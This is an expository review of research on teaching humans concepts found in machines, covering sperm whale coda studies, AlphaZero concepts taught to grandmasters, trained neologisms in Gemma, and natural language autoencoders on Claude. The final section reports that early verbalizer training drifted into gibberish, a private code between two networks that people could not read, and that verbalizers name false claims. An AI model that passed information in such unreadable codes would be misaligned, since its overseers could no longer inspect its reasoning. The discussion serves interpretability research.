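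Quintanilha, Virnelli and Zhang (2026), in *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda*, give another reason for caution about frequencies. They trained classifiers to recognise which of three family groups had produced a coda. On a random split of 1,383 codas, a simple classifier that used frequencies over time scored 0.77 and one that used only click timing scored 0.57, where 1 is perfect. When the test codas came from different dates than the training codas, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.54. Frequencies lost most of their advantage, perhaps because they partly reflected the recording conditions on a given day. The study did not test a-codas and i-codas, but tests of them should also use different dates for training and testing.

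Researchers have argued about the name "vowel" as much as about the pattern. Rendell calls the comparison "completely nonsense", because there is no evidence that whales respond to the difference. Denise Herzing, who studies dolphins, considers the pattern worth exploring but worries that the word will make people think of human language. The 2025 study defends the name as an analogy. It counts sounds as vowel-like if they fall into distinct types of resonance that the animal controls. It acknowledges that human vowels distinguish meanings and that nobody has shown the same for codas.

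This definition includes control, which is one of the disputed points. The labels "one-peak" and "two-peak" codas would describe the evidence without implying control. A label for a new pattern can add a claim that neither the model nor the measurements support.

### Whether the difference matters to whales

Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, that the number of peaks is related to the coda's rhythm. According to Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, codas with one common rhythm were split evenly between the two types, while those with other rhythms were mostly a-codas. The a-codas also tended to be shorter. The team concludes that whales control which type they produce. But Stephanie King, a marine biologist, had suggested to Science News that the pattern may reflect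 arousal. An excited whale might change both its rhythm and its resonance without intending to.

The balance also shifts near ships, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (2026). In more than 1,000 codas from 13 whales, a-codas were more common and clicks were closer together when ships were around. The researchers don't know whether the whales were communicating about the ships or the noise affected their calls. A simpler explanation for the change in type may be misclassification. The researchers had trouble classifying codas in noisy recordings, and an i-coda would look like an a-coda if noise hid one of its two peaks.

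*Music of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) studied 1,952 codas from another collection of recordings, using audio models to group clicks and whole codas by sound. Knowing which kinds of click a coda contained improved predictions of its group by 16 percentage points over timing alone. This supports the idea that codas differ in more than timing, though some improvement is unsurprising because a coda consists of its clicks. The groups also may not correspond to a-codas and i-codas.

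The whale studies came closer to a new concept than the Alzheimer's study did. Frequency peaks are a standard tool in the study of speech, but biologists had not previously sorted codas by their number of peaks. People can now apply this grouping to new recordings, whatever they call it. Both whale studies used recordings from the same project off Dominica, so the grouping still needs published tests on other populations.

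Whether whales also use the grouping is a separate question. Project CETI, the organisation behind the studies, is collecting data on where whales are and what they are doing when they produce each type. Those observations could show that the types go with different situations, but differences in arousal might still explain the link. A more direct test would be to play whales two codas with the same rhythm and loudness but different numbers of peaks, and see whether they respond differently.

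## Teaching a chess program's concepts to grandmasters

Even when nobody can describe a feature, a teacher can show pupils examples of it and then use new cases to test whether they have learned it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any person. They searched its internal activity for concepts that human players might lack, and taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters through examples instead of names. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports the results in more detail.

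### Human concepts in a self-taught program

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found counterparts of many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, never saw a human game, and could have ended up with concepts that have no human equivalent. They trained probes to recover human concepts from the network's activity, such as passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and the safety of the king. The probes recovered many concepts reliably, and often more accurately from the activity than from the board position that the network receives as input, so AlphaZero had computed something close to these concepts. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

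The probes tended to recover concepts only partially, so AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from the human one. Probes also can't show whether the program uses the information they find. McGrath and colleagues then divided AlphaZero's internal activity into factors without choosing concepts in advance. They could interpret some factors, such as a pattern of squares that the opponent's pieces can reach. But Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that most factors in the later layers remain uninterpreted.

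Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar difference between layers in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with 50–65% accuracy. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations, though the lower accuracy could also mean that the network discards information it no longer needs for choosing a move. Either way, the deeper layers are a sensible place to look for unfamiliar concepts, and Schut and colleagues concentrated on them.

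### Finding a direction behind a plan

AlphaZero combines a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that follows those suggestions through many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that the search rated best with lines that it explored and rated lower. They looked for a direction in the network's activity along which the best-rated line scored higher at every step.

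Write $z_t^+$ for the activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^-$ for the activity after $t$ moves of a rejected line, and $v$ for the direction. The search for $v$ is then

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$. Keeping this sum small leaves most of the numbers at zero. As written, a $v$ made up entirely of zeros also meets the conditions, so the method gives a useful answer only if the preferred line has to win by some margin.

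Suppose a layer has three units and the margin is 1. After the first move, the activity is $(2, 1, 0.5)$ on the preferred line and $(1, 1, 1)$ on the rejected one. After the second move, it is $(3, 0, 1)$ on the preferred line and $(1, 1, 1)$ on the rejected one. The direction $(1, 0, 0)$ scores the preferred line 2 and then 3, and the rejected line 1 both times, so it separates them by at least the margin at each step. The direction $(1, -1, 0)$ does too, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 2 instead of 1, so the method chooses $(1, 0, 0)$ over it.

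For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines with similar ratings, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also added rejected lines that branch off later from the preferred one, to make $v$ less likely to mix several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder divides up all of a model's activity, whereas this method starts from a decision and looks for one direction that could explain it. Such a direction is too easy to find. One layer has 16,384 numbers, and a few lines of play impose far fewer conditions, so some direction will almost always meet them, whether or not it represents a concept. Even if it does, every strong player may already know the concept. Most of the remaining work therefore went into filtering the candidates.

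The researchers had already limited the starting positions to those in which two versions of AlphaZero, with Elo ratings 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% in a match between the two. Concepts that explain the stronger version's choices in these positions are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Teaching a weaker network first

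A direction that represents a concept should apply to more than one position, and learning that concept should help a player. For each candidate direction, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which it separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They randomly split these positions into training and test sets.

The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It needed to understand chess but not the concept, so the researchers measured how often pupil and teacher preferred the same move:

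$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,m_s(x_i) = m_t(x_i)\,\big]$$

Here $m_s(x_i)$ and $m_t(x_i)$ are the top moves of the pupil and the teacher in position $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. The researchers took the latest version with an overlap below 0.2 as the pupil, then trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set. If its agreement with the teacher on the test set rose, the concept counted as teachable. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

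After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the pupils reached a level on the concept that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

A strong teacher might improve a weak pupil with any positions, so the researchers taught other pupils with random positions from AlphaZero's games. These pupils improved less on the concept than the pupils who studied examples chosen to teach it. But they improved less even on random positions. The chosen examples seem to be good teaching material in general, and part of what they teach may have little to do with the concept.

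### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The remaining filter was for novelty. As a first check, Schut and colleagues gave the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own, and counted how many independent directions they needed to describe the resulting activity. They needed 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's in one late layer, and 6,544 and 6,771 in another. AlphaZero's games therefore produced slightly more varied activity, by about 5% and 3%, although their board positions were no more varied than those in human games.

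Next, they scored each concept separately. Let $u_1^h, \dots, u_k^h$ be $k$ directions that describe the activity on human games, and $u_1^a, \dots, u_k^a$ the same number for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error left after rebuilding the concept as closely as possible from the human directions, and the second is the same error using AlphaZero's directions. In a made-up case with $k = 1$, the concept is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the human direction is $(1, 0)$ and AlphaZero's direction is $(0, 1)$. The errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28, and the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the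 concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and about 17 would pass both tests.

The score compares games, which are an imperfect record of what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but consider it too risky to play, or rarely get the chance because their opponents avoid it. AlphaZero's games also tend to be longer, so they may reach positions of a kind that people have studied but seldom see. Any positive score, however small, is enough for a concept to count as new.

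Schut and colleagues chose this measure because they found it hard to judge novelty directly. Almost any complex chess idea resembles a broader one that players already know, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage. They argue that an idea can still be new if it applies a known principle in a kind of position where players would normally do something else. They say the concepts they found often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, which is a weaker kind of novelty than an idea unrelated to anything players already know.

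### What the four grandmasters learned

The participants in the human study were four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the repeated ones. They never saw a name or description of any concept, or anything showing which concept a puzzle belonged to.

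| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16, so the count seems to omit one puzzle. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the grandmasters solved 11 more puzzles than before, and the first grandmaster accounted for five of these. If every puzzle were an independent trial, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

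Schut and colleagues also report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. By the usual formula, no set of whole-number changes with this pattern and average has a standard error below 0.32. The average improvement is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven that the published figure implies. Luck is still unlikely to explain the improvement, but the evidence against it is much weaker.

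One grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that the journal version describes at length. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the protection of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, even though this is a bad trade by the usual count (nine points for six). White would have a losing position if the pawn were not on h6.

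In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the move useful and the plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that what the two puzzles have in common is not immediately clear.

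To learn more about the new concept, they linked it to known ones in a graph, based on how strongly the concepts were related and how often they occurred together. The new concept was linked to space (control of territory on the board) and to recapturing pieces. These links suggest what the plans involve, but many chess plans gain space or win back material, so the links would hardly help a player recognise the concept.

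The rise from 0 to 2 puzzles solved is also weak evidence that the grandmaster had grasped the concept. Someone with a steady 25% chance of solving each puzzle would go from none of four to at least two of four about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, we should expect about one such rise without any learning.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero plays for more space despite having less material. In the examples, AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4 or a4. The grandmaster had only four puzzles and limited time to learn the concept.

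### Other explanations for the improvement

The grandmasters were given different puzzles before and after the lesson. Schut and colleagues allocated the puzzles at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could well have been easier by chance. They also mention overthinking as an influence on the scores.

The larger problem is that the study had no control group, and the journal version did not add one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. But even a top player who has just seen 12 surprising solutions has good reason to distrust the natural-looking move in the next 12 puzzles.

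The networks did have a control, which showed some general improvement. The researchers could have made a similar comparison with the grandmasters without adding concepts, because each player studied a different set and could also have been tested on the other players' sets. If players improved more on the concepts they had studied than on the others, a general change of approach could not explain the difference.

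An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. According to the preprint, the right move for the wrong reasons counted as wrong. This guards against lucky guesses but requires someone to judge the reasoning. The preprint also mentions a grandmaster who disputed one of AlphaZero's moves. Agreement is a reasonable measure if the aim is to learn what AlphaZero does, but showing that the players had become better at chess would require checking their moves with another engine or following their later results.

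The test also didn't require the grandmasters to tell the concepts apart. A grandmaster could have absorbed AlphaZero's general style and improved on all three or four concepts without noticing that they were different. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability (2025)* suggests a more direct test, in which the learner sees a new position and predicts whether the concept applies. Researchers can then compare the prediction with the machine's own value for that position. The paper also proposes that the model teach interactively, making up quizzes to find gaps in the learner's understanding.

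It is also uncertain how far the concepts extend beyond ordinary chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard positions. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is rated 2750 in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Some of its skill must therefore depend on familiar layouts, and AlphaZero's concepts could depend on them too.

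Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one. Hewitt and colleagues use the study to argue for coining new words and describe it less cautiously, saying that the concepts were "successfully taught".

### Teaching experiments with a control group

A much larger experiment has since compared people who could learn from machines with people who could not. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a simple game. Players made ten moves through a network of nodes, and each move won up to 400 points or lost up to 50. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because they led to the 400-point moves. People tend to avoid such losses, but a program found the strategy in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

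The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and then solved the same network on their own. They received no explanation of the strategy, and nobody told them whether their teacher was a person or a machine.

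Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy independently. In the 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it from demonstrations. Nine of these populations kept it in every later generation, and the other six lost it. In the last generation, four steps removed from the machines, the 15 populations still scored an estimated 229 points more than the all-human ones.

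In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach in writing. Some of the others never adopted the strategy, so leaving it out does not necessarily mean that a person used it but could not describe it.

The experiment shows that people can learn a useful strategy from a machine by example and pass it on. But accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is a familiar idea that the players had failed to apply, so they did not learn a concept they lacked words for. Brinkmann and colleagues expect lasting influence when a strategy is hard for people to discover, easy for them to learn, and visibly better than the alternatives. AlphaZero's plans probably meet the first condition, but their benefit is far less visible than that of a 400-point move. The detour with the bishop works only if White also finds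 the queen sacrifice several moves later. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold as an example of discoveries that people have not absorbed, since it predicts protein structures at a superhuman level but has not yet given biologists new intuitions.

Explanations in words do not always help. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning (2025)* describes a trial in which people had to choose informative measurements, such as where to test the water pressure in a system of pipes to find a single clog. A machine had learned a strategy for this, and a language model wrote explanations of it. People who received the explanations did no better than a control group who learned by themselves, either at this task or at applying what they had learned to other problems. The task differs too much from the points game to show that demonstrations work better than words, but the trial does show how comparison with a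 control group can reveal that a lesson taught nothing.

### Learning from machines in professional play

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for about a decade, on a scale that no experiment could match. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how much the outcome in each part of the board depended on the other parts. For each position, they used the engine KataGo to estimate who would control each point, added a stone at random, and noted which groups of stones and disputed areas had estimates that shifted together.

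These dependencies form a network of weighted links. The network's largest eigenvalue, which the researchers call strategic tension, summarises how entangled the position is. Two groups joined by a link of strength $w$ have a tension of $w$, while three groups all joined to one another by such links have $2w$. When tension is high, a move in one place can affect several others.

Go professionals sustained more tension after 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, than from 2000 to 2015, and came closer to the engine Leela Zero. The rise began around 2008, however, which Cerioli and colleagues note coincides with earlier advances in Go programs. The change is consistent with players absorbing a machine's way of handling the whole board without putting it into words, but other changes in professional training or fashion could also have contributed, and there is no comparison group of professionals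 who never used engines.

### Explaining engine moves in words

Press and Golubev asked language models to explain a chess engine's moves, the opposite approach to teaching by example. Each explanation consisted of motifs, which are properties of a position that a short program can check, such as whether one side has a passed pawn. They tested whether a motif distinguished positions that followed the engine's best move from positions that followed a weaker one, and did not look inside the engine.

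The test used 24 new positions for each move. Eight kept the advantage, eight came after the weaker move, and eight came after the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. The motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. This penalises motifs that merely describe the board, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", because they tend to be true of the third group too.

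When asked directly, the language model Fable 5 averaged 0.031. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the model build up a collection of motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then picks the most relevant. With BinProp, Fable 5 averaged 0.296, the highest of the eight models tested. Flipping a coin for each position would do better, averaging about 0.35. That average is below one half because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, each on eight positions, and the lowest is usually below one half. A motif that describes similar positions in the same way will often get a whole group wrong and so score zero.

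The models may have missed ideas that a strong player could name, so the low scores don't show that the engine's moves rely on concepts without words. Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time (confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). Two players judging the same pair of explanations agreed only 63% of the time.

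## Whether existing words can be enough

Hewitt and colleagues think that missing words are a general obstacle to understanding AI, and propose coining new ones, called neologisms. Their argument is that machines and people have different concepts, that existing words can't refer to machine concepts concisely, and that both people and machines can learn new words for them.

### Whether models come to share human concepts

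The main objection to the claim that human and machine concepts differ is that the difference may be temporary. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and code, so the overlap between the two sets of concepts seems to have grown. Larger models trained on more data might eventually close the gap.

Two hypotheses give reasons to think existing words can be enough. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. Nobody could track every molecule in a litre of gas, but its temperature and pressure predict most of its effects on its surroundings. Any system that learns to predict gases efficiently should therefore learn something like temperature. Huh and colleagues proposed the second, the Platonic representation hypothesis,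 in 2024. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, neural networks become more alike internally as they grow and improve, even when some process images and others text, because they all approach the same statistical picture of the world.

Researchers test this by comparing how two models arrange the same inputs. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activity in model A is closest to that of input $i$, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. One measure of agreement is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

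$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\rvert}{k}$$

If the three nearest neighbours of "wolf" are "dog", "fox" and "coyote" in one model and "dog", "fox" and "sheep" in the other, the overlap for "wolf" is 2/3.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores can rise simply because networks get deeper or wider. To correct for this, they used random permutations to work out what each score would be by chance. For neighbour overlap, we can do this by shuffling which input goes with which activity in one of the models. With 1,000 inputs and $k = 10$, the shuffled overlap would be about 0.01, so a real overlap of 0.3 would be clearly above chance.

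After the correction, measures of the models' overall arrangement of inputs showed little convergence, but neighbour overlap was still significant, even between image and text models. An input had similar neighbours in different models, but its distances from them differed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies of convergence reach different conclusions partly because they use different criteria for alignment. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations.

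Agreement about which things are similar does not guarantee shared concepts. Speakers of English and Yélî Dnye could agree that shallow sea looks more like the sky than like blood, although only English has a word for blue. Two models could likewise agree on which inputs are similar but draw the boundaries between groups in different places.

These tests also compare models with each other, so they don't show whether models are becoming more like people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* derives the more relevant prediction that larger and better models should also match brain activity more closely if brains share the common representation. But even if models converge on an accurate picture of the world, they may go beyond human concepts in the process. For example, a protein model that captured every real pattern in proteins would have concepts missing from Swiss-Prot.

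In a related reply, Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman machines to widen the gap, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. This is plausible, but better performance doesn't require new concepts. A calculator uses ordinary arithmetic to outperform people, and a chess program could win by applying familiar ideas to many more positions. The grandmasters' improvement is weak but more direct evidence that some of the machines' concepts differ from people's.

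### Whether long descriptions are enough

Even if machines have concepts that people lack, English may be able to describe them. People often learn something new without coining a word for it, by combining things they already know into a longer description.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, though it could be long and cumbersome. This concession weakens the claim in their title, that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary. Their remaining argument is about efficiency. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

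Even when existing words can describe a concept, the length of the description can still determine whether people manage to understand it. Suppose an explanation uses ten unnamed concepts, and describing each one takes 20 words. That adds a manageable 200 words. If each description depends on ten more unnamed concepts, describing those takes about 2,000 words, and one further level takes about 20,000. If each concept has a name, a reader can learn one level at a time. Chess players benefit from words like "fork" and "pin" for the same reason.

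Some researchers would rather skip words and map all of a network's circuits in detail. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of it. Hewitt and colleagues think a useful word, such as "doomscroll", leaves out most details but is more informative than "thing". This example of the worm shows that a complete map can be insufficient for understanding, but it doesn't show that new words would supply what is missing.

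Hewitt and colleagues also argue that familiar labels encourage people to see human concepts in machines. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with the M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. The new name is a useful warning, but readers would still need a description or examples to learn what the differences are.

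### Referring to a concept without understanding it

The prophage feature in Evo 2 already has a unique name, 19746, but someone who knows only that number can't predict when the feature is active. A newly coined word would be no more informative at first.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recall a similar point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. The length of a stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but somebody could know that a metre is the length of that stick and still have no idea how long a metre is.

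Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They think a good new word should refer to something within the learner's reach, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not alone. The grandmasters were suitable pupils because the concepts were within their reach.

The obvious way to test whether a person has learned a new word is to see if they can apply it to new cases. Hewitt and colleagues instead count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model, for example to control its answers. This standard is easier to meet because people can control a model without understanding it, as *AudioSAE* did with Whisper.

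### New words for length, diversity and "good"

A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only their embeddings. Each training example has a prompt $x$ that contains the new word $w$, a response $y_c$ that the model should prefer, and a response $y_r$ that it should avoid. Training looks for the embedding $E_w$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

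$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

The first experiment taught Gemma a new word for a human concept, keeping a response to a requested length. The word replaced "ensure" in "ensure that the response is…", in prompts that asked for 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000. On the test questions, Gemma never met the length requirement when the prompt used "ensure", but met it much more often when the prompt used the new word.

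Another new word was meant to produce more varied answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, wrote several different answers to each question, and Gemma learned to prefer each new answer to the previous one. Gemma was then tested on repeatedly guessing a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within $n$ guesses with probability $1 - (8/9)^n$, which is 69% for ten guesses. Without the new word, Gemma's guesses were nearly always 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses. The new word greatly increased that chance. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that they had communicated the concept of diversity, but Gemma may have learned something narrower, such as avoiding its usual first answer.

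Only the last experiment was designed to teach people something about the model. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word, $\text{good}_M$, to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely $\text{good}_M$" tiramisu recipe and refused when asked for an "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" one, although the training had never included "not". Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely $\text{good}_M$" answers and 3.2 for the "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" ones. The difference is modest partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4.

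People can learn from this that Gemma gives high scores to rich language and low scores to refusals. But the concept already had an English description, "answers that Gemma scores highly", which refers to the concept without explaining it. Both prompts in the comparison used the new word, so the scores don't show what it adds to the ordinary word "good". A better way to test understanding would be to show people some $\text{good}_M$ answers and have them predict Gemma's scores for others.

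### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found that a model can often describe a new word in plain English, although its training included no descriptions. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a newer version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each word closed:

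$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

Gemma's normal answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples for "short" averaged 90. The new word closed 105% of this gap, which works out to answers of about 55 words.

To get a description of each new word, the researchers asked Gemma a set of 12 questions about it, such as what characterises the responses the word leads to. They also asked nearly the same questions without the word, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the results as an instruction. They then checked the description with a "plug-in evaluation", replacing the new word in the prompt with the description and measuring the same behaviour. They did the same with single words that Gemma had listed as synonyms.

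| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing words can be enough. However, all seven concepts were familiar and easy to describe in English.

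A description can also pass this check and still mislead a human reader. For wrong answers, the description given to Gemma was to write random words or strings of characters, cut answers short, and include spelling mistakes. Gemini rated the resulting answers about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training examples. But someone who read the description would expect gibberish, and might not recognise a fluent answer with false facts as an example of the same concept. The evaluation measures only how wrong the answers are, so it can't distinguish gibberish from fluent false answers.

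Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects the models in a way that people wouldn't expect. Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain why they share it.

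"Lack" is therefore a word used in an unfamiliar way for a concept people already have, brevity. It still shows a danger in models' explanations. A model may use an English word that affects models differently than its ordinary meaning would suggest, and a reader who takes the word at face value will misunderstand it.

The researchers also trained a word for a concept without an obvious English name, namely answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. The plug-in results cover only the seven simple concepts, so they don't measure how well Gemma can describe this word.

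### Models trained to describe internal activity

In the neologism experiments, people chose each concept and supplied or selected the examples. To find a concept that only machines have, a model would have to describe activity that nobody has interpreted yet.

One approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activity, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in *Activation Oracles*. Their models gave useful answers in settings that differed from their training. But in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of training needs examples for which researchers already know the right answer. Nobody could write those answers for a concept that no human has.

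Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoid the problem by training two copies of the model together. The verbalizer receives the activity $h$ from one layer and writes a text $z$ of less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, $AR$, receives only this text and tries to recover the activity. Training reduces the average error

$$\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

so a text is good if it lets the reconstructor recover $h$. On three Claude models, the texts preserved about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. This is like a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary has been replaced by English.

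The descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a likely native Russian speaker well before it wrote anything in Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

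That concept was unexpected, but English had words for it. If the activity included a concept without a name, the verbalizer could describe it at length, list several similar concepts, use a private code, or leave it out.

The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries that Claude wrote, and a penalty keeps its later texts close to that style. In early runs without this preparation, some texts degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction improved, so two networks can evidently exchange information in a private code that people can't read. In the final version, paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the measures that keep the texts readable may also make the verbalizer less likely to report anything that is hard to put into ordinary English.

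If a nameless concept accounted for only 2% of the variation, a verbalizer that ignored it could still preserve up to 98%. Real verbalizers lose 20% to 40% of the variation, and nobody knows how much of that is noise, fine detail or concepts that the texts can't express.

Naming similar concepts is a subtler problem, because it can improve reconstruction even when the claims are false. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer named a particular historical source that the text didn't mention. When claims were removed from the descriptions one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most. Removing false claims on a related subject hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims, though these differences were noisy. The verbalizer might therefore describe a concept that English has no word for by naming several familiar concepts close to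 it, none of them right.

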